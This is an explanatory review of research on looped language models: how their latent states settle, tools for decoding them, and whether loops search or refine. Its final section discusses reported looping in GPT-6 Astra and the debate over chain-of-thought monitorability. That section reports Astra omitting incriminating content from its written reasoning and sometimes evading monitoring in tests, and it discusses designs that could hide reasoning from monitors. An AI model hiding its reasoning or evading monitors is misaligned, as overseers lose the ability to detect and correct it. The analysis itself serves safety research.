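They removed this step from the released models and tested them on evaluating Boolean circuits, a yes-or-no task. With the step, the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 64% at four loops and 58% at 32 (chance is 50%). Without it, the model scored zero from the fourth loop onwards. The size of the state changed by at most a factor of about two, so runaway growth was not the cause. The model no longer gave either valid answer, apparently because its last layers could decode only the kind of state that training produced.

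They then trained models of 19 million parameters from scratch with four loops, 16 with the normalisation step and 16 without it. On circuits, accuracy changed with the number of loops as follows.

| | 4 loops | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With normalisation between loops | 96.3% | 77.2% | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| Without it | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 93.2% |

The released Ouro needs this step, but the step makes small models worse at running for more loops. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the state grows without the step, so each loop changes the state by a smaller proportion and the loop settles. They did not measure these changes directly. The effect was weaker on a second task, pointer following, where the difference at 32 loops was no longer statistically significant.

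These models kept answers they already had on circuits like those in training. They did not learn to solve deeper circuits, so the experiment tests for overthinking and not for logical extrapolation. Another result suggests that keeping an answer may need little learned iteration. Viakhirev and colleagues took an ordinary 24-layer transformer, trained without looping, and ran its whole stack eight times. It still got 83% of the circuits right, compared with 91% for a six-layer block trained with four loops and run for 32, also eight times its trained number. With six training runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant. On the pointer task, the looped model had a larger lead, 96% to 74%.

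Huginn, whose training included some runs with many iterations, remained stable on the circuits. It scored about 45% at every setting from 32 to 256 iterations, so the extra iterations did not help. The score is below chance because some of its replies were not valid answers.

### A loop that trains itself out of a job

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built language models that make the fixed point explicit. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer called the backbone first proposes an output state y_0. A smaller module then refines it:

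y_{t+1} = T(y_t, y_0)

The loop receives the proposal y_0 at every iteration, which is a form of recall. A solver runs until the state almost stops changing, and the model computes its prediction from that state. Training uses the equilibrium-network formula with the same shortcut as HRM.

The 770-million-parameter Attractor Model had a perplexity of 12.09 on held-out text, better than Parcae's 12.49, and nearly matched the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. Training Attractor Models took 25% to 31% less computation than training Parcae models across the three sizes tested.

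At test time, Parcae's results improved with each iteration up to about eight, the average number used in its training, and then levelled off. Surprisingly, the Attractor Models did best after a single iteration, and the largest reached its best results with none. The smallest, with 140 million parameters, did as well with no iterations as Parcae of the same size did with eight.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. The model can read a prediction from either the backbone's proposal or the fixed point. When training corrects the fixed point, it also corrects the backbone that supplied the starting state, and the proposal moves towards the fixed point the solver would reach. The solver contributes substantially early in training, but later the backbone has learned to do most of the solver's work in one pass.

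In these models the loop mainly helps to train the backbone. ARC Prize found something similar in HRM, where training with many segments helped more than running many segments at test time. Running an Attractor Model for longer gives a more exact solution to an equation that the backbone has already nearly solved. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad count this as an advantage, since it keeps the benefits of looping without the delay. It also means that even reliable convergence to a fixed point gives a model nothing further to work out.

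This result covers next-token prediction and general benchmarks. A single pass may not be able to replace the iterations on Sudoku, where Krishna and colleagues found that a loop could keep finding solutions for hundreds of passes. Long loops may be less useful for text, because most tokens are easy to predict and a model can spread a difficult calculation over many written words.

Among the models that do depend on their loops, accuracy levels off or falls near the number of iterations used in training, which is about eight for Parcae and four for Ouro. The number of iterations therefore acts more like the depth of an ordinary network, which a user can reduce to save time, than like thinking time that can be extended indefinitely. To show that a language model can think longer in its latent state, researchers would need problems that it fails with its usual number of loops and solves with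 more. The small networks of Kohli and colleagues passed such a test on questions with more hops than any in training, but their training questions had increased in depth one hop at a time, and web text provides no such curriculum.

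## How the latent state moves through the loops of a language model

Accuracy at different loop counts shows when extra loops stop helping a language model, but not what a loop does to the latent state. To study this, researchers measure how the state moves from one loop to the next and translate it into words before the loop has finished. They agree fairly well about the movement but much less about the words, partly because all their tools can give misleading results.

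### Tools for following a state

For each token, Huginn's latent state is a list of 5,280 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 5,280-dimensional space that moves with each loop. The simplest measurements of this movement are the length of each step and the angle between one step and the next. For example, if a state of only two numbers moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and then to (4, 2), the steps are (4, 0) and (0, 2), which have lengths 4 and 2 and meet at a right angle. Researchers usually report the angle as a cosine, which is 1 for steps in the same direction and 0 for steps at right angles (orthogonal).

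Shrinking steps suggest that the state is settling. The cosine similarity between whole states can be high even when the state is not settling. For example, a state that moves from (100, 0) to (101, 1) has a cosine of almost 1 with its earlier self, but it would grow without limit if it kept taking steps like this one. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this in randomly initialised models without recall. The state grew at every loop, and states from different loops had high cosine similarity only because each step was small relative to the whole state.

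Researchers use principal component analysis to draw a path through thousands of dimensions. It finds the few directions along which the states vary most. A plot of the first two leaves out movement in every other direction, so two points that overlap in the plot may be far apart, just as a spiral staircase seen from above looks like a circle.

The logit lens applies the output layer to an intermediate state, which gives a ranking of words instead of a geometric description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where C might enter the top 20 candidates at the sixth layer and reach first place at the last. The method assumes that the intermediate state is already in the format the output layer expects, and its results are correlational, so they cannot show that the model uses the word. The format assumption is a problem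 in Huginn because the coda normally comes between the loop and the output. Some researchers therefore run the state through the coda first and call this the coda lens.

The last tool counts how often the top-ranked word changes from loop to loop, and ignores changes below first place. Suppose three words score 5, 3 and 1. If the next loop changes the scores to 8, 6 and 4, every score rises by the same amount and the model's preferences stay the same. If it changes them to 5, 4.5 and 1, the second word gains on the first, but the count misses this because the top word is the same. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, separate these cases mathematically for Huginn and Ouro. They also note that an intermediate answer can agree with the final one while both are wrong, so early agreement is not evidence that the model found the right answer early.

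### Small steps inside a block, larger ones between blocks

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured steps and angles in a small model, about the size of GPT-2, that they trained on 300 million tokens. Of its 12 layers, layers 4 and 7 each repeat alone, layers 5 and 6 repeat as a pair, and the rest run once.

Within each repeated group, the steps shrank quickly, usually within five to ten iterations. In two-dimensional plots, the state traced a tight arc inside each group, then made a much larger jump to the next. Pappone and colleagues conclude that loops make fine adjustments, while moving through the network's depth produces a slower, larger drift. The jumps cross from one set of weights to another, so they may reflect the change of layers more than the looping.

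In the later stages of training, the cosines between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or angles of 50 to 60 degrees. The paper describes the steps as increasingly orthogonal, but these angles are well short of 90 degrees. Each step still points largely the same way as the one before, with a steady turn.

From this spiral Pappone and colleagues derived a rule for stopping the loop early. If Δ_k is the step at iteration k, they define the acceleration as

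a_k = ‖Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}‖

and stop once it has been below a threshold twice in a row. They compared this with two rules that Geiping and colleagues had used for Huginn. One stops when the step itself is short, and the other stops when the predicted distribution over next words barely changes. As they raised the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01, the acceleration rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. The rule based on predictions also kept its quality but was slower, because it has to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary at each iteration. The rule based on step length lost quality sharply at the highest threshold.

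Their explanation is that step length can level off while the direction keeps turning, and that the acceleration drops once the turning becomes regular. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this. If two successive steps have the same length d and a cosine of c between them, the acceleration is d × √(2 − 2c). This equals d at c = 0.5 and 0.84d at c = 0.65, so in a steady spiral the acceleration levels off at almost the same value as the step length. While the steps are still shrinking, the acceleration is larger than the step length. For example, if the latest step is half as long as the one before and c is 0.5, the acceleration is 1.7 times the latest step. So at the same threshold, the acceleration rule tends to run the loop for longer, and requiring two low readings adds to this. Since they plotted quality against the threshold, some of the rule's advantage over step length may come from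 stopping later.

### Every layer in the loop has its own resting place

Pappone and colleagues' model has three short loops, whereas Huginn, Ouro and Parcae repeat one longer block. Blayney and colleagues studied what happens to the state between the layers of such a block. Suppose the rule used earlier, which halves a number and adds 3, is split into two layers, one for each step. The block has a fixed point at 6. Once the state reaches 6, it is always 3 after the halving layer and 6 after the adding layer. The state repeats the same cycle in every iteration, so the state after each layer has its own fixed point. Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any block that reaches a fixed point. In the limit cycles of the maze networks, by contrast, the state differed from one complete iteration to the next.

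They ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop. That distance is always zero in the last loop, so only the timing of its fall is informative. It fell within a few loops in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, but the state of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting.

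Geiping and colleagues had noticed that the states of some Huginn tokens orbit instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found that about 0.02% of tokens in a whole test set failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% when the prompt began with the long description of Huginn's persona that Geiping and colleagues had used in their plots. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by looking at the states' paths, but the behaviour was rare under every setting they tried.

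Every loop uses the same weights, so when the state stops changing, the attention patterns must stop changing too, and each loop repeats the same work. In an ordinary transformer, broadly speaking, early layers mix information between words, middle layers build the representations most useful for other tasks, and late layers narrow down the next word. Blayney and colleagues measured these three stages by how widely attention spreads, how well a linear probe on each layer answers science questions, and how accurate the logit lens is. In most of the models, each loop went through all the stages of a comparable ordinary network in order.

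The repetition is clearest in Ouro because it has no coda to turn the state into a prediction, so each loop ends with a state the output layer can decode. The early layers of the next loop convert that state back into a form that is harder to decode, and the late layers make it decodable again, so logit-lens accuracy follows a U shape within later loops. Huginn was the exception, with attention that spread in a pattern unlike that of any ordinary model in the comparison and probe accuracy that rose over about ten loops before levelling off.

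Repeated stages are consistent with a loop that revises the same estimate, but also with one that takes a new step each time. For example, the pointer-following networks of Sesodia and colleagues would have to look up a link and write down a node on every pass, even though the node changed.

In another experiment, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the state each loop carries forward. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing, and prediction error rose when the models ran more than 16 loops. With ρ at 0.25, the error stayed level, so stability prevented the extra loops from increasing error, but they didn't reduce it either.

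### Eight models compared

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) applied the same measurements to eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. The three models with recall are Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo (a looped conversion of OLMo). The five without recall are the two sizes of Ouro, their two Thinking versions, and LoopUS (a looped conversion of a small Qwen model).

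They counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. In the models with recall, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. The tokens in LoopUS, whose loop contains a gate that smooths the state, also settled. In Ouro-2.6B, 93% to 96% of tokens settled, but in Ouro-1.4B only 10% to 19% did, which agrees with the drift that Blayney and colleagues saw in that model. Even though most of its tokens settle, Ouro-2.6B becomes less accurate after its fourth loop.

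In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in a written answer already had their final top-ranked word after the first iteration. Between 73% and 88% of the later change in the predictions came after that word had stopped changing, and it mainly widened that word's lead. Huginn again differed, with only a third of its tokens fixed after one iteration. It took eight to eleven of the 16 iterations for 90% of them to reach their final word, and the top-ranked word for a typical token changed about one and a half times.

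Problem difficulty had almost no effect on the number of changes per token, which differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three. These results are close to what Moosa and colleagues found with learned halting on school mathematics, and the same explanations may apply.

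Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether more loops improve next-word prediction by measuring accuracy on the prompt, where the true next word is known. The base Ouro models, trained with four loops, did best at the third or fourth. By the sixth loop, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy had dropped from 60.5% to 58.0%. The Thinking models mostly did best at the first or second loop. By the last loop, the smaller Thinking model's predictions had changed from right to wrong on 9.1% of prompt tokens and from wrong to right on 7.0%. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all of the gain in the first ten iterations, and then stayed level. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained two to four points early on.

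The result for the Thinking models shows how narrow this measurement is. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the same models needed at least three loops to do their best on competition problems. Evidently, loops that make a model worse at predicting the wording of a question can still be needed to answer it well.

For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the right word but the last one did not. A majority vote over all iterations never beat the best single iteration, so these correct predictions are not easy to identify.

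### What noise does to the loop

Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt, before the model wrote its answer. A strength of 4 means noise four times as large as the state. Models with recall were largely unaffected even at a strength of 50. Ouro's answers survived a strength of 1, and LoopUS's survived 0.5. At 4, every model without recall produced broken text or fluent text on an unrelated subject.

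At intermediate noise strengths, safety training failed while the model was still fluent. At a strength of 2, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of safety-related requests, compared with 73% without noise. The model rarely helped with the requests it no longer refused. In the 73 such cases that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, it followed the harmful request in 12, answered a harmless misreading of it in 24, and in 25 began a reasoning trace that never reached an answer.

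The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge, because the models with recall start from random numbers and receive the prompt again at every iteration, so noise in the starting state destroys nothing those models need. In Ouro, the starting state is the prompt. Bansal and colleagues saw the same contrast when they erased the states of their maze networks. In both cases, recovery is not evidence that the loop checks its answer.

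### Looking for a chain of thought in Huginn

A latent state that settles could still pass through meaningful steps first. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps in Huginn using arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1. They told the model to reply with only the final answer and ran it for 16 iterations. If Huginn solved the problem in stages, the intermediate result, 6, should climb the ranking of likely words before the answer, 7.

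Huginn solved only 19% of the 2,000 problems. From those, Lu and colleagues kept the 67 in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both digits rose in rank together within the first few iterations, and at no stage was the intermediate result ahead while the final one had yet to appear. The final result generally ranked higher. They report that the two swapped places around the sixth iteration in most examples, which might mean that the model re-evaluated the total using the intermediate result, but they left this for later work.

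Even the rise of the 6 is hard to interpret, because the comparison word was "the", and a model predicting a number will rank every digit above "the". A digit with no part in the sum would have been a better control. The averages could also hide stages that occur at different iterations in different problems.

Lu and colleagues then found that the decoded tokens depended on the lens. After the last of the block's four layers, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification". They suggest that the last layer has to prepare its output for both the coda and the next iteration, which may force that output into a different format. If a study used one lens at every layer, intermediate results would seem to appear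 and disappear in a four-layer cycle.

The accuracy results were consistent with the rankings. On school mathematics problems without written working, Huginn solved 3.1% with four iterations, 4.9% with 32, and no more with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 25% under strict marking and 38% under lenient marking, so the loop replaces very little of a written chain of thought.

### 47 + 38, one loop at a time

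Ouro's latent state is easier to read than Huginn's because Ouro's training scored a prediction at the end of each loop. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) followed the sum 47 + 38 through the four loops of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model. They could apply the output layer directly at the end of each loop, but for the layers in the middle they used a Jacobian lens, which translates the state into a form the output layer can decode. To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the state at one layer changes the state at the end of the loop, averaged over 1,000 passages of text.

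During the first loop, the answer can't be read from either the state or the middle layers. By the end of the second, the state decodes to "eighty", but the middle layers have not settled on a result. The third loop changes little. The middle layers do not settle on the answer, 85, until the fourth loop.

The tens digit appears two loops before the full sum is settled. "Eighty" already includes the carry, since 40 and 30 make only 70. Either the network had added 7 and 8 by the second loop, or it had estimated that the total must be a little under 90. The published readings can't distinguish between these, but in both cases a partial answer becomes exact without the network trying a total and rejecting it.

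Two other prompts took fewer loops. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Ouro ranked Paris first by the end of the first loop. For one about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it went through "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the middle layers of the first loop and reached Italy by the second loop. On ordinary text, the word at the end of the third loop already matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

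Wang and Reid then changed the states. In one experiment, they swapped a concept that the answer depended on for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Swapping it in the second, third and fourth loops worked in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they swapped it in the second loop alone. In the failures, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the second loop but fell to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first. The later loops had recomputed the original answer from the rest of the prompt.

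Huginn depends on its prompt even more directly. Wang and Reid started it on one prompt, then replaced the copy it receives at each iteration with a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer followed the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the switch after 12 of the 16 iterations. The old answer faded within about two iterations. They conclude that Huginn continuously recomputes its state from the input rather than storing earlier results. A search that had to remember which candidates it had ruled out would need a longer memory, unless it could work out the rejections again from the prompt each time.

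On Huginn, their lens works only over a distance of about two iterations. When they fitted lenses at unevenly spaced iterations, ideas seemed to build up through the loop, but the build-up disappeared when they fitted a lens at every iteration. The lens also cannot detect anything that isn't influencing the next word, so it would miss an alternative held in reserve.

### Wrong answers that turn right

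Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, reached a much bolder conclusion than Lu and colleagues about the same model. They gave Huginn 260 four-choice questions, each with its answers in 25 random orders, and used the coda lens to track the probability of each answer over 30 iterations. One question says that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are. Huginn at first gave all four answers similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", then moved to "echinoderm".

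They counted a case as backtracking when one answer ranked first for at least three iterations, then another ranked first for at least three and was still first at the end. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these, the abandoned answer was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new answer was right. Accuracy was 34% higher with backtracking than without it. If that is a relative difference, accuracy without backtracking was about 39%. Huginn took 54% more iterations to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

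von Busch (2026), in a five-week project for the AI safety course provider BlueDot, also decoded Huginn's states on arithmetic and logic problems and saw answers shift from incorrect to correct. He describes the states as "sometimes interpretable" and the findings as preliminary.

These findings do not contradict Lu and colleagues, who looked for an intermediate result on the way to the answer. Cui and Ye tracked a choice between four answers printed in the prompt, and that choice can change without any intermediate result. They read the state only at the end of each complete iteration, where Lu and colleagues had found that the coda lens works. They also followed questions one at a time, so a shift at the fifth iteration in one question and the twelfth in another remained visible.

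Luo and Yu measured how much of the shifting is correction by comparing Huginn's answer after various numbers of iterations with its answer after 32, on 128 questions from each of two tests.

| Test and iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 | 25 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| MMLU, 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| MMLU, 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
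| ARC-Challenge, 1 | 22 | 23 | 58 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8 | 21 | 12 | 44 | 51 |
| ARC-Challenge, 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 99 |

Huginn does change wrong answers to right ones, but from the first iteration onwards it switched between two wrong answers more often on both tests. On ARC-Challenge it ended with 27 right answers, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing. Luo and Yu scored the answer letters here, a format that Huginn handles badly, so its results might look better on Cui and Ye's questions. Even so, Cui and Ye's percentages for abandoned answers cover only the three wrong options and add up to 100, which would mean that Huginn never abandoned a right answer, though it often did in Luo and Yu's data.

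### Comparing alternatives or refining an answer

The starfish case counts as search only if the network drops "fish" as a result of evaluating it. The change in the most probable answer doesn't show this, because the prompt says that starfish aren't fish, and the probability of "fish" would also fall in a network that took several iterations to combine that sentence with the question. Any network that spreads its probability over four answers will lower one as it raises another.

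One result suggests that the changes are more than drift. Luo and Yu took the changes in Huginn's four answer scores and reassigned them among the answers in every possible way, keeping their sizes the same. On MMLU, the current leader stayed ahead to the end in 78.1% of cases, compared with 82.3% under reassignment. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 69.5% and 76.5%. Huginn's later iterations thus overturn the leading answer more often than chance would. But on ARC-Challenge, the largest share of the extra switches went from one wrong answer to another, so whatever overturns the leader is poor at selecting the right answer. Ouro showed no clear difference between the actual and reassigned changes.

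The closest case in Ouro to a rejected candidate is another question about the boot-shaped country, which asks for its currency before 2002. Wang and Reid counted the places in the network where each word formed part of the state. "Euro", which is naturally associated with 2002, was most widespread in the second loop and then fell from 259 places to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. Ouro correctly answered the lira. The euro's decline resembles the rejection of a candidate, but Italy and the euro are not alternatives, since Italy is a step toward the answer and the euro is a possible answer. Wang and Reid did not test whether finding Italy caused the euro to fade.

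*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026) claims in its subtitle that Huginn "secretly encodes reward signals in its latent thoughts". A signal for how good a line of thought is could supply the missing evaluation step, but it would still have to affect the loop. In HRM, the readable signal for broken Sudoku rules did not seem to do so.

On present evidence, the loops of Huginn and Ouro refine an answer. They sharpen a partial result, recompute it from the prompt when something disturbs it, and sometimes overturn an early guess. But none of these studies shows the network evaluating a candidate and rejecting it as a result.

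Smaller models allow stronger evidence. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studies models that compute a series of latent states before answering questions about chains of up to eight links. It swaps the destinations of two links at a chosen depth, one on the correct chain and one on a decoy chain, and compares the latent states for the two versions. In the model whose states pass through a narrow bottleneck, a swap further along the chain affected only later states. Transplanting a state from one version into the other could redirect the answer. The paper concludes that this model may carry out a "soft" forward search. However, the states of a network that followed only the correct chain would also change when its next link moved. To settle this, one would need to measure whether the states also represent the decoy chain, and whether they drop it when it leads nowhere.

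## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over hidden reasoning

Researchers could study Huginn and Ouro by running them for extra loops and changing their latent states. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship language model, which reportedly also repeats some of its layers. That report started a public argument in September 2026 about how much a model should be able to compute before it writes something people can read.

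AI companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading their models' chains of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that paper with several critics who later took the opposite side over Astra.

### What OpenAI has and hasn't confirmed

The claim came from *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which the technology news site The Information published on 1 September 2026. According to the forum essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the design to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible.

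Pachocki replied on X within hours, blaming "confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph is the network of operations that leads from input to output, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which implies that it uses some. Pachocki also promised to share more details of the architecture.

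No published technical document confirms how many layers Astra repeats, how many times it repeats them, or whether the number of repetitions varies from token to token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, does not mention repeated layers in its training section.

The loop count can't be inferred from Pachocki's figure either. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses 120 as an illustration. On that assumption, Astra could perform up to 240 layer evaluations per token, which could mean a block of 120 layers run twice, 60 layers run four times or 24 run ten times. The guess in the forum essay is three or four loops, and Alexander assumes two to four.

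### Counting the steps between readable words

A language model can do a computation of almost any length by writing down its intermediate results. Opaque serial depth measures how long a computation it can do without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, each written token is such a point, so the measure covers the computation of a single token.

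Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the totals. Consider a network with one input, two layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes two steps.
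- Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at once, adds them in two steps and applies the function, which takes four steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes three steps.

The depth is therefore at most nine. Strictly defined, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the researchers calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

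On this measure, a 32-layer block looped twice has about the same opaque depth as a stack of 64 separate layers, since both run 64 layers before producing a token. Other designs are far deeper. If a network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, as classical recurrent networks do, its opaque depth grows with the length of the text. If it also feeds its final state back in place of written reasoning, the hidden computation can pass through all its layers again at every step.

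The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that drafts a whole passage at once and revises it in up to 48 steps. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the model's depth is at most 23,571, about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't, its depth is roughly 48 times larger, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. Similarly, a looped transformer's depth would fall to that of a single loop if the word decoded after each loop counted as readable.

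*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a stricter standard that would rule this out. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it starts out producing imitations of human-made material, such as text or code, and outputs only tokens that took their meaning from that training. Developers must not then alter the model so that the tokens represent another kind of data, or send training gradients back through them. The state a looped transformer passes between loops fails these conditions even if an output layer can turn it into a word, because the next loop receives the full array of numbers.

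Sheffield and colleagues find that depth by this measure has grown slowly across open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They want developers to report it, partly because developers can calculate it before training begins. But the measure doesn't capture most of what later training does to the written reasoning, so a model could have a low score and still write a chain of thought that nobody can follow.

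### Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text and says the model is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

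Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it out. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if Fable 5.1 succeeded on 20% of tasks, its odds would be 0.25 and Astra's would be 2.15, which is a success rate of about 68%.

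In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he gives reasons other than looping. He says that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning itself. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better initial training has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

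Looping is not on this list, but it is compatible with the last reason. If repeating layers makes a model more capable per token, the gain would appear as this kind of unwritten ability. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an ordinary model of similar size and training, and it has published no such comparison.

Looping adds computation between the words of a chain of thought and doesn't by itself replace them. Huginn and Ouro can both write out their reasoning, and Astra does too. Some coverage overstated the change, including Kahn's claim that the only natural-language output of a looped model is its final answer.

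### The argument that little has changed

A commentator who posts as thebes argues that effective depth matters much more for monitoring than architectural details, and that 32 layers looped twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers used once. As Alexander explains the argument, looping is another way to add layers, and developers had been adding them for years with few objections. On this view, if a hidden plan needs 1,000 layers of computation, an ordinary 1,000-layer model is as worrying as a 100-layer model looped ten times.

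The forum essay suggests that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth, because its shared weights limit what it can compute.

The decoding experiments give some evidence that looped models could be easier to read, because researchers can turn Ouro's state into a word after every loop. But Huginn, whose training scored only the last prediction, was harder to read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was trained like Ouro or like Huginn. Even where decoding works, one word per loop gives a monitor much less information than a sentence of written reasoning.

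### The argument that looping is a dial

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Pachocki's figure describes only how OpenAI runs Astra now. It would also be true of a model whose "dial" OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether many more iterations could improve performance, perhaps after a little further training, and whether the design makes it natural to raise the depth in future models.

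The forum essay explains that an ordinary model's depth can't be adjusted this way because each new layer makes training slower and more expensive, and nobody can add layers once the model is in use. A developer could train a looped model with few loops and raise the number afterwards. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could eventually add enough loops to end monitoring of the chain of thought, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of a TechCrunch story.

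Published language models have seldom gained from running more loops than they trained with, which suggests that it is hard to improve a model by adding loops after training. This doesn't settle Greenblatt's question, because OpenAI could have trained Astra with more loops than it now uses, and nobody has published an experiment with more loops at anything like Astra's size.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a different objection, which would apply even if the number of steps never changed. He had asked experts in circuit complexity, who told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. In his view, a model that takes hundreds of steps to write a token has a "fake bound". The objection also applies to ordinary models with as many layers.

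Proposed limits vary widely, partly because people count depth differently. The researcher Fabien Roger would stop describing a model as relying mainly on text once it could perform more than 100,000 serial operations without writing any text. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 400 operations per pass, so it could loop 250 times before reaching the limit. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, the largest Gemma 3 model would reach 100,000 in about nine loops. Most of the gap between 250 and nine loops must come from what each method counts as an operation.

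A factor of two may also matter more than it sounds. The forum essay's author worked on a study of how long a task, measured in human working time, models can complete without written reasoning. In that study, models with 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The author warns that the experiments had several confounders, and expects extra loops to add less than extra layers.

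### Whether rivals will follow

Many critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further "even if OpenAI doesn't" and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. According to Mynet, which cites TechCrunch, The Information reported discussions of the technique at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

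People inside OpenAI had already asked for such a standard. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Greenblatt drafted a proposal over the summer for companies to avoid designs that let models reason longer without writing. OpenAI's Mikita Balesni shared it with colleagues, and by August he and others there had written a similar one. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Balesni as calling a proposal to avoid such designs "among the top things we should do as an industry" to lower the risk from AI.

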